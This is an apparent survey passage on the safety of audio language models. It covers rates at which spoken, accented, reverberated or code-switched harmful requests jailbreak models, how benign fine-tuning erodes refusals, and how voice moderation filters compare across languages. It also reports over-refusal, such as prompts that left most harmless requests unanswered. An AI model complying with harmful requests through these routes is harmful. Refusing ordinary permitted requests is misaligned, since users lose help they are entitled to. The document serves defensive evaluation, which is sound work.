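| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.6 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.1 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni (Alibaba) | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 5.4 | 12.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio (Alibaba) | 10.9 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | 16.1 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
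| Voxtral (Mistral) | 21.9 | 18.4 | 0.8 |

The first three are commercial models, and anyone can download the other five. GPT-realtime-2 has the lowest unsafe rate, but it misunderstood about one request in ten, so its training to refuse harmful requests explains only part of that low rate.

On average, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. The downloadable models account for most of this gap. Voxtral gave unsafe answers to about 14% of the English requests and 28% of the French and Spanish ones, while GPT-realtime-2 stayed below 3% in every language.

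Models gave more unsafe or controversial answers in Spanish, Italian and French than in English, even after a statistical analysis allowed for differences between requests, speakers and models. The difference between German and English could be due to chance. The published results use only recordings from the half of the volunteers who agreed to release them. These volunteers include three speakers of French, three of Spanish and four of German, so one or two unusual voices could affect the figures for a single language.

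The true unsafe rates are probably higher than the rates based on GPT-5.5's labels. People checked 250 of the answers, and GPT-5.5 had labelled only 57% of the ones they considered unsafe as "unsafe" and most of the rest as "controversial".

These averages also combine spoken and written requests, because only about a quarter of the RedVox entries contain a spoken harmful request. The rest pair harmful text with irrelevant audio.

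### The same request, typed and spoken

For a more direct comparison, Savoldi and colleagues also sent the typed requests with no sound attached. They compare the results by their odds:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds of an unsafe or controversial answer were about 2.6 times as high for spoken requests as for typed ones. If a model gave such answers to 10% of typed requests, it would give them to about 23% of spoken ones.

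Attaching silent audio to a typed request raised the odds by a factor of about 1.7, mainly in the downloadable models. The words were the same and there was no speech to mishear, so audio must also affect refusal in some other way.

Switching from typed to spoken requests raised the odds 1.7 to 1.9 times as much in German, Italian and Spanish as in English. The extra increase in French was smaller and could be due to chance. This is the best evidence in RedVox that speech weakens refusals more outside English, and it is more relevant to voice assistants than the averages of 5.1% and 10.0%.

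Every RedVox request includes a typed question, which helps the model understand what the user wants. Somebody talking to a phone wouldn't normally type one.

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) tested entirely spoken requests, using synthetic voices and five older models. The average jailbreak success rate across six European languages was 3.9% for typed requests and 6.2% for spoken ones. German had the largest gap, with 3.9% for text and 12.3% for speech. In English, the models complied slightly less often with speech (2.0%) than with text (2.4%).

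*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a gap in English too. It tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, first as text and then in a synthetic American voice. Jailbreak success averaged 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech, but results varied widely between models. LLaMA-Omni, a research model, complied with 9.6% of the typed requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones, while Qwen2-Audio's rates were almost the same (6.9% and 7.3%). Two other models complied less often with speech, probably because they were bad at understanding it.

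Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, report a larger loss for Qwen2-Audio. By their measure, it was about 31% less safe with spoken requests than typed ones, and Phi-4-Multimodal was about 22% less safe. Their harmful requests differed from those Peng and colleagues used, and they graded the answers on four levels instead of counting only clear compliance. A single test is therefore not enough to establish how much safety a model loses when the request is spoken.

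### How much an accent matters

A Nigerian or Kenyan who speaks English to an assistant might expect weaker safeguards because of an unfamiliar accent. The accent study by Roh and colleagues gives little support for this. It used one synthetic voice for each of six regional kinds of English. These are the jailbreak success rates, in percent, with a separate set of columns for MERaLiON, a model from Singapore:

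| English accent | Clean speech, average of five models | Clean speech, MERaLiON | Speech with room reverberation, MERaLiON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2.4 | 4.5 | 52.3 |
| Kenya | 2.4 | 4.0 | 61.3 |
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 4.5 | 53.0 |
| Philippines | 2.2 | 3.3 | 55.0 |
| Singapore | 3.2 | 3.8 | 54.3 |
| South Africa | 2.7 | 4.0 | 58.8 |

The average for clean speech is 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for American English. The study's most striking figure, 61% for Kenyan English, comes from one model after the researchers added reverberation, the reflection of sound off walls. Reverberation also raised that model's rate for Australian English to 52%. Averaged over the five models, the rates with reverberation were between about 30% and 34% for all six accents, so reverberation accounts for nearly all of the increase.

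Accent might still matter more when the recording is bad. With another kind of reverberation, the average was about 40% for the Kenyan voice and 33% for the Australian one. But there was only one voice per accent, so the difference could come from the voice rather than the accent.

Other distortions had weaker effects. Adding an echo raised the average for the six accents to about 11%, and making the voices sound whispered raised it only to about 4%.

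The results for reverberation are also hard to explain. With room reverberation, Whisper had a word error rate of about 50% on the Australian recordings and about 101% on the Kenyan ones. All five models use parts of Whisper, yet they appeared to comply with many requests that it could hardly transcribe. They may recover more of the meaning than Whisper's transcripts show. Alternatively, some answers may have contained unsafe content without doing what the speaker asked. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and the researchers report checking its labels by hand only for speech with an echo.

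Roh and colleagues also used synthetic voices built for other languages to read the requests in English. Average jailbreak success ranged from 2.8% for the Chinese voices to 19.3% for the Japanese voices. These figures are weak evidence of what would happen with Chinese or Japanese people speaking English, because a speech synthesiser that applies Japanese sounds to English text can make errors that no person would.

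Peng and colleagues also found small effects, with average jailbreak success rates of 22.1% for British English, 23.8% for Australian English and 24.5% for Indian English. Savoldi and colleagues used human recordings to compare five native and 13 non-native speakers of English. For five of the eight models, the difference between the two groups was negligible or could be due to chance. It was largest for GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more answers that were safe by accident.

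Aloufi and colleagues found less reassuring results when the same harmful request was spoken in different accents. Phi-4-Multimodal's answers differed most between African accents and English or American ones, and Qwen2-Audio's between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. The study measured how unequal the answers were, but not which speakers got the more harmful ones. It also treated "African" as a single accent, although Yoruba and Zulu speakers pronounce English very differently.

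An accent in clean speech therefore seems unlikely to disable a safeguard by itself. For many speakers, being misunderstood is probably the more common problem. However, these results are for English and are weak evidence of how a model would respond to the same person speaking Yoruba.

### Two languages in one sentence

*SpeechJBB* tests code-switching with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, in the same five languages as RedVox and in all ten pairs of them. In each mixed request, roughly half of the words are in the second language. A speech synthesiser read the requests aloud, and native speakers checked both the texts and the recordings. GPT-4.1 then classified the answers. These are the averages for harmful requests over nine models, in percent:

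| Language of the request | Jailbreak success | Refusal | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 16.4 | 81.5 | 2.0 |
| English mixed with another language | 17.0 | 79.3 | 3.7 |
| Two languages other than English | 20.9 | 69.8 | 9.3 |

Mixing in English raised jailbreak success by an average of only 0.6 percentage points, with increases for six models and decreases for three. This is the more relevant comparison for people in Ghana or Nigeria who mix English with Twi or Yoruba, though the European languages tested have far more training data than either. In the typed tests in African languages, mixing in English also changed jailbreak success very little for most models.

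Mixtures without English had a clearer effect, jailbreaking eight of the nine models more often than requests in a single language did. The success rate rose from 6.8% to 16.8% for GPT-4o, for example, and from 4.6% to 14.2% for Gemma 3n, a small Google model. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the single-language average includes English, which usually has the lowest rate. If the English rate were 8%, the other four languages would average 18.5%, and about half of the increase to 20.9% would disappear.

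SALMONN, an older research model, was the exception. Its jailbreak success rate fell from 24.8% for one language to 10.7% for mixtures without English, probably because it became even more likely to refuse when it understood less. It also refused 62% of the harmless requests in a single language and failed almost completely when asked to transcribe speech, so the drop doesn't look like better judgement about harm.

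### Does misunderstanding explain the results?

*SpeechJBB* attributes the higher jailbreak success rate for mixed languages to weak safety training rather than misunderstanding. Models answered 70.9% of harmless requests in one language but only 55.7% in mixtures without English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models clearly understood the mixtures less well. Jailbreak success rose even though poorer understanding alone should have lowered it, since a model can't give a useful answer to a harmful request it doesn't understand.

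This argument is sound but limited, and excluding deflections strengthens it. Without them, models complied with 16.7% of harmful requests in a single language and 23.1% of those in mixtures of languages other than English.

One reason for caution is that a model may understand the task but miss the word that shows why it is harmful. For example, it might hear a question about getting into a house but miss that the house belongs to somebody else. It could then help a burglar whose request it would have refused if it had heard every word. Results on the harmless requests can't rule this out.

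A second possible explanation for the increase in jailbreak success is that GPT-4.1 misclassified some answers. Two people checked 180 of its decisions and agreed with it less often for mixtures without English (77%) than for one language (88%). Most disagreements were about whether an answer was harmful or a deflection. Misclassification would account for the whole increase if about a fifth of the answers to these mixtures that GPT-4.1 labeled harmful were actually deflections. Across all conditions, the two people disagreed with about a fifth of its harmful labels. But such errors also affect the rate for one language, so they probably explain only part of the increase.

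The fall in refusals is more certain, because the human raters and GPT-4.1 almost never disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal or harmful. Refusals fell by nearly 12 percentage points, while deflections rose by about seven and harmful answers by between four and five. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains most of the fall in refusals, but not all of the rise in harmful answers.

A model that understands speech well can evidently still be poor at refusing harmful requests. Voxtral solved 73% of a set of spoken maths problems but complied with 48% of the harmful requests across all language conditions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% and complied with 5%. The maths problems were all in one language, so this comparison between models can't explain why a particular model refuses less often when two languages are mixed.

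*SpeechJBB* also found that inserting nonsense words into speech raised average jailbreak success from 18.4% to as much as 24.6%, although the models seldom interpreted those words as harmful. It didn't test the hesitations and false starts of natural speech, which could have a similar effect or none.

One remedy is to tell the model to work out in English what the user means and check the intent before answering. This lowered Voxtral's jailbreak success rate from 48% to 22%, but also lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 83% to 22%. GPT-4o became barely safer, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 84% to 8%. Leaving so many harmless requests unanswered could be worse for users of a voice assistant than the original problem.

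### Why refusals learned from text may not carry over

Developers usually build an audio-native model from a text model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. They add an audio encoder and train the combined model to answer speech. The text model's refusals will carry over to speech only if the encoder's output for a spoken request affects the model in roughly the same way as the typed words would. This isn't guaranteed, because the later training may include few harmful spoken requests.

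To look for the problem inside three models, Peng and colleagues plotted the numbers that each model computes in its last layer for harmless and harmful requests, placing similar ones close together. In LLaMA-Omni, whose jailbreak success rose from 9.6% to 58.9%, typed harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, but the spoken ones merged into one. In Qwen2-Audio, which refused typed and spoken requests about equally well, spoken harmful and harmless requests stayed in separate groups.

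The pattern fits the explanation, but such plots can distort distances, and two models are too few to establish a cause. Separate groups show that the model represents harmful and harmless requests differently, but not that it uses this difference to decide whether to refuse.

The third model, GLM-4-Voice, turns speech into discrete units and processes them together with text. Jailbreaks succeeded at similar rates in text (18.7%) and speech (19.5%), and Peng and colleagues consider this design the most promising for safety, though their evidence is mostly from English. Osakuade and King found that in Mandarin and Yoruba, discrete units preserve vowels well but lose much of the tone. A design that helps a model recognise harmful requests in English could therefore make it harder for the model to distinguish Yoruba words that differ only in tone, such as those for "vehicle" and "husband". Neither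 study compares the two effects.

### How ordinary training can weaken refusals

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They fine-tuned three audio-native models on harmless spoken questions and answers, as a developer might to adapt a model to a new task. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with 0.2% to 7.7% of harmful spoken requests. After fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless recordings, the rate rose in eight of nine tests on the same requests, to at most 33%. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful requests raised it to 87% in the worst case.

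The encoders stayed fixed during the training, so the encoded sound was the same before and after. The change must have come from how the language model responded to it.

Roh and colleagues then measured a "refusal direction". Let h be the list of numbers inside the model at a given layer, just after it has received a request. The direction is the difference between two averages:

r = average h for refused requests − average h for requests the model complied with

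refusal signal = (h · r) / ‖r‖

A high signal means the model's state resembles the one in which it refused before fine-tuning. After Audio Flamingo 3, an Nvidia model, was fine-tuned on recorded questions, the signal fell sharply in its later layers, and it fell most in the versions that complied most often. Jailbreak success rose from 7.7% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on written transcripts of the same questions left the signal almost intact, and jailbreak success fell to 2.1%.

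This suggests that refusing speech and refusing text are partly separate skills, at least in this model. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni showed the opposite pattern. Its jailbreak success rate rose more after training on transcripts (16.4%) than on recordings (9.4%). Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model connects its encoder to the language model, so a developer can't assume results from one design will apply to another.

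The researchers conclude that the models still detect the harm but stop refusing. The fixed encoder doesn't prove this, since it shows only that the information remains available to the language model. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal direction is also unreliable, because the original model refused 519 requests and complied with only one, so the average for complied requests describes a single request. There is better evidence in the finding that jailbreak success on the main test fell to nearly zero in most cases when the researchers added a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. The models could hardly have followed this instruction without being able to recognise harm.

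The finding matters for languages with little training data, because fine-tuning is the obvious way to improve a model's Yoruba or Bambara. Fine-tuning on only harmless recordings might weaken the model's refusals while improving its understanding. The experiments didn't include such languages, but a developer could test for the problem by comparing refusals before and after fine-tuning.

An output filter offers some protection when a model fails to refuse. In tests by Peng and colleagues, using Llama Guard 3 to check the models' written answers cut jailbreak success for plain spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4%. The filter worked much less well against deliberately engineered recordings, the most effective of which still succeeded 81% of the time. Because it checks the answer rather than the speech, a misheard request doesn't directly affect its accuracy. But it has to work in the language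 of the answer, and in the *AFRIGUARD* tests described above, Llama Guard tended to miss harmful requests in African languages. Its success with English answers may therefore not carry over to Yoruba ones.

### The missing languages

RedVox, *SpeechJBB* and the accent study by Roh and colleagues contain no requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese or Thai. The accent study's Chinese voices read English sentences, so the pitch of a syllable didn't determine which word the speaker meant.

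Developers' own documents rarely fill the gap. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 38 models that accept speech and follow instructions. Only 11 report a safety test and specify its languages, and three others discuss safety without naming any. Three of the 38, or 8%, report tests in more than one language or in a language other than English:

- Microsoft tested Phi-4-Multimodal with speech in eight languages, but has not released the test data.
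- The developers of Raon Speech tested it in English and Korean.
- SeaLLMs-Audio, a family of models for Southeast Asia, is the third.

Companies may run other tests that they don't publish, but users and outside researchers can't rely on those.

Another test, *VoxSafeBench*, covers English and Mandarin. According to Savoldi and colleagues, it measures whether models respond appropriately when the right answer depends on cues in the voice rather than on the words. It doesn't measure how often models refuse plainly harmful requests in Mandarin, or what happens when they mistake one tone for another.

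The European results can't simply be extended to these languages, because speech has two opposing effects. If u is the share of harmful requests that a model understands and c is the share of those with which it complies, then:

jailbreak success rate = u × c

Suppose a model understands 90% of harmful requests typed in Yoruba and complies with 20% of those it understands, giving a jailbreak success rate of 18%. When people speak the requests, it might understand only 50% but comply with 30% of those, because its refusals transfer poorly to speech. The success rate would then be 15%, so the model would appear slightly safer with spoken requests even though it was more likely to comply with the ones it understood.

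Peng and colleagues translated their requests into nine languages and found that language affected jailbreak success much more than accent did. The success rate dropped outside English, which they suspect is due to limited training data. RedVox found the opposite, and the difference may depend on how well the models understood each language. Peng and colleagues' scoring can't confirm this because it doesn't separate refusals from deflections.

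To learn whether speech weakens safeguards in Yoruba, researchers would need to give the same models the same harmful and harmless requests in typed and spoken Yoruba. Some of the harmless requests should differ from a harmful one only in tone.

Finding people to record harmful speech may be difficult. Of the RedVox volunteers who answered a questionnaire, 61.5% were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, and many feared someone would recognise their voice. That risk would be greater in a language with few speakers, where a recording might reach people who know the volunteer.

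## Moderating the transcript or the recording

A developer can apply an input filter to a transcript of the user's speech or to the recording. The choice matters most in languages that recognisers transcribe badly. A text filter inherits the recogniser's errors, such as "husband" for "vehicle" in the Yoruba car seller's request. An audio filter doesn't depend on the recogniser, but it can also confuse the two words, and its mistakes are harder to find.

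Companies use both methods. OpenAI ran its moderation classifier on transcripts of what users and GPT-4o said, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. Roblox, a gaming platform with voice chat, classifies recordings of players' speech.

### Checking the transcript

In transcript moderation, software cuts the speech into pieces, usually at pauses, and a recogniser transcribes each piece. A text classifier then scores the transcript for each kind of harm. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request or flags it for a person to check.

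The main advantage of moderating the transcript is that people can read it. If a filter blocks the car seller, a moderator who reads Yoruba can see that the transcript has *ọkọ* ("husband") where the seller said "car." A seller who can't read could have the transcript read aloud and notice the wrong tone.

Some text filters also mark the words that led to their decision. In *MUTEX*, Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) trained such a filter on 14,342 Urdu texts in which people had marked the toxic words. Its F1 for finding those words was only 60%, but in about a third of its errors it found an insult and marked too much or too little of it, and a moderator could still use those marks.

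Developers can also train a text filter without recording anyone. Besides *AfriHate*, they can use the labelled tweets in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo from *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024). But tweets contain different errors from a speech recogniser's transcripts, and people may choose other words when they insult someone aloud.

Transcription also takes time. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at 180 to 220 milliseconds for a small recogniser, plus 50 to 100 for a text classifier. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* notes that with an audio-native model, the transcript can arrive after the model has started to generate its reply. To address this, LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes holding back the reply until a filter has checked the transcript. This makes every user wait, including those with harmless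 requests.

Checking the reply causes less delay. By default, OpenAI's software for building voice agents checks the text of a spoken reply every 100 characters. It can usually do this before the user hears the words, because the model generates text faster than the voice speaks it.

### What the words leave out

"I know where your children go to school" can be a friendly remark or a threat depending on how it is said, but the transcript is the same. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) measures how much such differences in voice change a system's decisions. A pipeline that passed only Whisper's words to a language model behaved almost identically with the recording and with a written version of it, and the difference of 0.01 could be chance. The difference rose to 0.06 when the transcript included labels for emotions and background sounds, and eight audio-native systems reacted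 even more strongly.

But a model that receives the sound may not use it much. The speech models in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) retained information about the voice but didn't use it in their answers. They also did worse than pipelines when there was background noise, so skipping the transcript doesn't protect a system from mishearing.

Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 32,561 English clips for *Beyond Content*. They consider 6,728 of these toxic only because of how the speaker sounds. They asked several models whether the harm in a clip came from the words, the voice or both. For harm in the voice, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 20%. A classifier that Ba and colleagues trained on their own clips reached 83%.

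That lead probably overstates the advantage of Ba and colleagues' classifier. It was the only system trained on their labels, and it may partly have learned to recognise the speech synthesiser, which read harmless sentences in the voices of characters they chose for a sinister or sexual manner. The clips that are toxic only in voice are also mainly sarcasm, horror and sexual content. These categories matter for voice chat, but sarcasm is seldom a reason for an assistant to refuse a request.

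A classifier trained on English speech to detect angry voices might misjudge the pitch of ordinary sentences in a tonal language, but none of these studies tested for that.

### Checking the recording

An audio classifier computes a score from latents, an encoder's numerical description of the sound. VoiceSHIELD-Small uses the encoder from a small version of Whisper. It averages all the latents in a clip:

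h = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

Here each e is one latent and T is the number of latents. A small network then classifies the average, h, as safe or malicious. "Malicious" mostly means an attempt to manipulate the voice system, for example by asking it to reveal a password.

On a mid-range graphics card, this takes 90 to 120 milliseconds, compared with 280 to 350 when the system must also finish a transcript. Whisper's decoder can write the transcript from the same latents while the classifier works, so a moderator still gets something to read. But the classifier doesn't use the transcript, so the transcript can't fully explain its decision. If the classifier flags the car seller and the transcript correctly has "vehicle", a moderator can't tell whether the classifier mistook the word for "husband" or reacted to something else, such as noise.

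Ranjan and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.2% on 947 clips. The classifier missed seven of 300 malicious clips and flagged one of 647 safe ones, a clip in which a speaker with a non-native accent overlapped with another voice. But actors recorded all the clips in English in a studio, and some of the safe ones are easy to classify, such as "Set a timer for 10 minutes." They also say that the classifier won't work reliably in other languages.

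VoiceSHIELD-Small's averaging could be a particular problem for tonal languages. The model extends every short clip to 30 seconds and averages the resulting 1,500 latents. A vowel that lasts a fifth of a second accounts for ten of them, or less than 1% of the average. Ranjan and colleagues consider it an advantage that averaging reduces the influence of brief sounds, but in Yoruba a brief fall in pitch can be the only difference between the words for "vehicle" and "husband". The actual loss may be smaller, because Whisper's encoder spreads information about each sound across many latents.

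An audio classifier also needs labelled recordings in each language. Labelling takes a lot of work, though less than transcribing. For *ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 11 native speakers spent about 900 hours labelling 93 hours of Mandarin. At least four of them listened to each clip, so each listener needed roughly two and a half hours per hour of speech. Transcribing an hour of Bambara took 17 to 36 hours. Labellers also don't have to write the language, which is an advantage where few people can.

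Finding enough toxic clips to label is difficult. Luo and colleagues transcribed 770,000 clips automatically and used a text classifier to select about 52,000, of which 16,727 turned out to be toxic. If 1% of randomly chosen clips were toxic, they would have had to listen to about 1.7 million to find as many. Researchers can't use this shortcut in a language without a good speech recogniser, although keyword spotting could do some of the selection.

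### Roblox's classifier

Roblox also started with transcripts. According to Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety*, the company had almost no labelled speech at first, so it transcribed players' conversations with open speech recognisers and ran its existing text filter on the results. It then trained an audio classifier, using the filter's decisions as labels. Transcribing every conversation on the platform would have been too slow, and Roblox found the audio classifier much faster and equally accurate.

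An audio classifier trained in this way doesn't need a recogniser when it runs, but its training depends on one. Roblox says the method tolerates some wrong labels, and random errors may cancel out over thousands of hours of audio. But if a Yoruba recogniser regularly writes "husband" for "vehicle", the audio classifier could learn to flag people selling cars.

In June 2026, Roblox released the third version of its voice safety classifier for anyone to download. It was trained on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people, according to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). The first version was trained on 2,400 hours of machine-labelled speech, all in English. The third covers 30 languages and looks for violations such as harassment, discrimination, sexual content and requests for personal information.

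Roblox set a separate threshold for each language so that the classifier flags 1% of harmless clips. At that setting, its average recall (the share of violations it catches) is 61% when the languages that Roblox's players speak most get more weight, and about 48% when every language counts equally.

Roblox's model card lists a recall of 69.6% for Thai, second only to Polish (75.2%), and 61.1% for Chinese. Recall is much lower for Hungarian (30.4%) and Czech (29.5%), neither of which is tonal. Lexical tone alone therefore doesn't prevent an audio classifier from working well. Differences in training hours might explain much of the variation, but Roblox doesn't say how many hours each language had.

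Arabic is the only African language on the list, with a recall of 30.2%. The Thai result is encouraging for Yoruba and Igbo, but the classifier supports neither. It detects abuse between players, so even its recall in Thai may poorly predict how many harmful requests to an assistant it would catch.

### False alarms when abuse is rare

The model card also gives a precision of 92.7% for Thai. Precision is the share of flagged clips that really contain a violation, and it depends heavily on how common violations are:

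precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of clips that contain a violation, r is the recall, and f is the false positive rate (the share of harmless clips that the classifier flags).

Suppose 1% of Thai clips contain a violation. In a set of 100,000 clips, the classifier would catch 696 of the 1,000 clips with violations and wrongly flag 1% of the 99,000 harmless clips, or 990. Its precision would be about 41%, because 696 of the 1,686 flagged clips would contain a violation. If one clip in 1,000 contained a violation, the precision would be below 7%.

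The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how common violations were in Roblox's test recordings. The last two columns of this table are calculations from the published figures, in percent:

| Language | Recall | Reported precision | Violations in the test set | Precision if 1% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2 | 94.9 | 20 | 43 |
| Thai | 69.6 | 92.7 | 15 | 41 |
| English | 67.9 | 68.5 | 3 | 41 |
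| Chinese | 61.1 | 78.4 | 6 | 38 |
| Hungarian | 30.4 | 70.1 | 7 | 23 |
| Arabic | 30.2 | 79.5 | 11 | 23 |
| Czech | 29.5 | 67.1 | 6 | 23 |

The reported precision is much higher for Thai than for English, almost entirely because violations are more common in the Thai test set. If violations were equally common in both test sets, precision would be about the same for the two languages.

Differences between test sets also make the recall figures hard to compare. If the Thai clips contain mostly loud swearing and the Czech ones mostly veiled insults, the Thai test is easier. The table doesn't show what kinds of violations each set contains, but sets with such different shares of violations may well differ in other ways.

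Roblox warns that false alarms are more likely when the classifier checks all conversations than when it checks only those that players have reported. In its first trials, the company set cautious thresholds and used the results to notify players about their language, so a false alarm meant an undeserved warning. An assistant that refuses every flagged request would instead leave a wrongly flagged user without help.

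### Which method catches more

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest direct comparison. It trains a classifier that accepts speech or text, and tests it on recordings in 30 languages and on Whisper's transcripts of them. The scores are AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic clip above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Language | Recording | Transcript | Toxic clips in the test |
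|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.78 | 0.74 | 140 |
| Vietnamese | 0.84 | 0.80 | 185 |
| Swahili | 0.68 | 0.67 | 89 |
| Dutch | 0.87 | 0.76 | 174 |
| Greek | 0.68 | 0.79 | 118 |
| English | 0.63 | 0.75 | 486 |
| Average of 30 languages | 0.79 | 0.80 | |

Moderating the recording worked slightly better than moderating the transcript in the two tonal languages, Mandarin and Vietnamese, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Dutch and Greek, which are not tonal, show much larger differences in opposite directions. On average, the two methods were about equal by this measure. They were also about equal in an earlier version of the test with 21 languages, which *Seamless* (2023) describes.

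The small number of toxic clips is a serious limitation. When Costa-jussà and colleagues set a threshold for Swahili, the classifier caught 2% of toxic recordings in one part of the data and 61% in another. They also chose most of the clips by searching text for signs of toxicity, so the test contains few clips that are hostile only in tone of voice and probably favours moderating transcripts.

The Mandarin clips in *ToxicTone* have the same bias, and whether recordings worked better than transcripts depended on the speech encoder. A classifier that used transcripts had an F1 of 57.5%. One that used recordings had an F1 of 54.0% with a speech encoder from the same family, but 60.9% with a different one. Combining the transcript with two kinds of information from the sound gave the best result, 64.2%. Transcripts alone were best at identifying threats, though the data include only about 560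 clips with a threatening tone.

Text filters also make mistakes unrelated to transcription, often flagging harmless remarks that mention an ethnic or religious group. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, checked 1,954 English and Spanish clips from *MuTox* and found that 21% of the transcripts were wrong. Correcting the transcripts improved the filters' overall accuracy but hardly reduced these false alarms. Letting the *MuTox* classifier use the audio did reduce them. But Detoxify, a text-only filter, also raised few of them, so a better text filter might solve the problem without audio.

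No similar comparison exists for Yoruba, Igbo or Bambara. A simple calculation with invented filters shows what the choice would depend on. Suppose that a harmful request has three critical words. A text filter catches 90% of harmful requests if the recogniser gets all three right, and none if it gets any of them wrong. An audio filter catches 60% regardless. If w is the word error rate and errors are independent, the text filter does better when:

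0.9 × (1 − w)³ > 0.6

That is true only if w is below about 13%. These are the results for the best word error rates in the tests described earlier:

| Language | Word error rate | Text filter catches | Audio filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, unscripted | 7.1% | 72% | 60% |
| Yoruba, unscripted | 27.1% | 35% | 60% |
| Bambara, read aloud | 46.8% | 14% | 60% |

The break-even point changes a lot with the assumptions. A text filter that also caught 30% of the requests with damaged transcripts would do better than the audio filter up to a word error rate of about 21%. If the audio filter caught only 30%, as Roblox's does in Czech, the text filter would do better up to about 31%, a range that would include Yoruba. The calculation also ignores false alarms and counts harmless spelling differences as errors, which inflates the error rate for Bambara especially.

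For Swahili, transcripts look like the better starting point, since recognition is fairly good and labelled text already exists. The case for audio moderation is strongest in Bambara, where recognition is poor and few people can correct transcripts. But the 60% figure is an assumption, and a developer would first have to collect enough labelled Bambara speech to come close to it. For Yoruba, the answer depends on how good an audio classifier would be, which is unknown because nobody has built one.

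### AudioGuard's two filters

A developer can also use both methods at once. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) runs two filters side by side. One transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text. The other classifies the sound to detect a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and noises such as gunfire or screams.

Each filter produces scores between 0 and 1, and a set of rules combines them. A rule might block a clip if the scores for "child's voice" and "sexual content" are both at least 0.5. Developers can change the rules without retraining either filter, and a moderator can see which rule applied. The choice of thresholds strongly affects accuracy, which averaged 87% on the researchers' own test with thresholds of 0.5, but only 36% with 0.1 and 40% with 0.9.

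Over seven sets of recordings, AudioGuard was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3. An answer counted as right only if the system identified both the risk in the sound and the risk in the words. The gap was widest on speech that combined a risky voice with risky content, where AudioGuard scored 83.2% and Gemini 35.7%. On that set, the two scored almost the same for the words alone (93.6% and 93.4%). Gemini lost points mainly because it didn't identify the speaker, but who is speaking is often irrelevant to whether an assistant should answer.

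Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. On one outside test, AudioGuard's accuracy for sound and words together (91.3%) exceeds its accuracy for words alone (86.2%), which is impossible if both figures use the same clips and scoring, so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

Kang and colleagues trained the text filter only on English and tested it in 17 languages. Its F1 was 0.86 in English, 0.69 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.60 in Czech and 0.56 in Hindi. Training on English improved the score in every language, but a large gap remained. Chinese was not unusually difficult, much as in Roblox's results. The test used machine translations and synthetic speech, which is usually clearer than a real conversation. Arabic was the only African language included.

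The most useful finding for languages with poor speech recognition is that a text filter becomes more accurate when it is trained on transcripts with realistic mistakes. Kang and colleagues made such transcripts by turning written examples into synthetic speech and transcribing it. Training on them raised the filter's average accuracy on English speech from 91.7% to 94.8%, which removed more than a third of its errors.

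A developer could do the same in Yoruba. The filter can't recover a word that the recogniser got wrong, but it might learn that "I want to sell my husband" is often a transcription error and treat the sentence less harshly. The developer would need a synthesiser that pronounces Yoruba tones correctly. The recogniser would also make fewer errors on clean synthetic speech than on a trader speaking in a market, so recordings of real speakers would be better.

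AudioGuard has no other way to correct the error, because only its text filter processes words. Its sound filter could identify a celebrity selling a car, but it could not distinguish the word for "vehicle" from the word for "husband". To check the words independently of the transcript, a developer would need an audio classifier trained on speech in that language, as Roblox has for Thai.

AudioGuard takes 1.4 seconds per clip on average, which is a long pause in a conversation. Gemini takes 3.2 seconds, but that includes sending the recording over the internet, while AudioGuard ran on a local machine.

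### Privacy and storage

A recording reveals more than a transcript. It can identify the speaker and suggest the person's age, mood, health or home region. In a language with few speakers, a moderator might recognise the voice. A system that looks for public figures' voices, as AudioGuard does, has to compare every user's voice with its list. Kang and colleagues call for more research on how this affects privacy and fairness.

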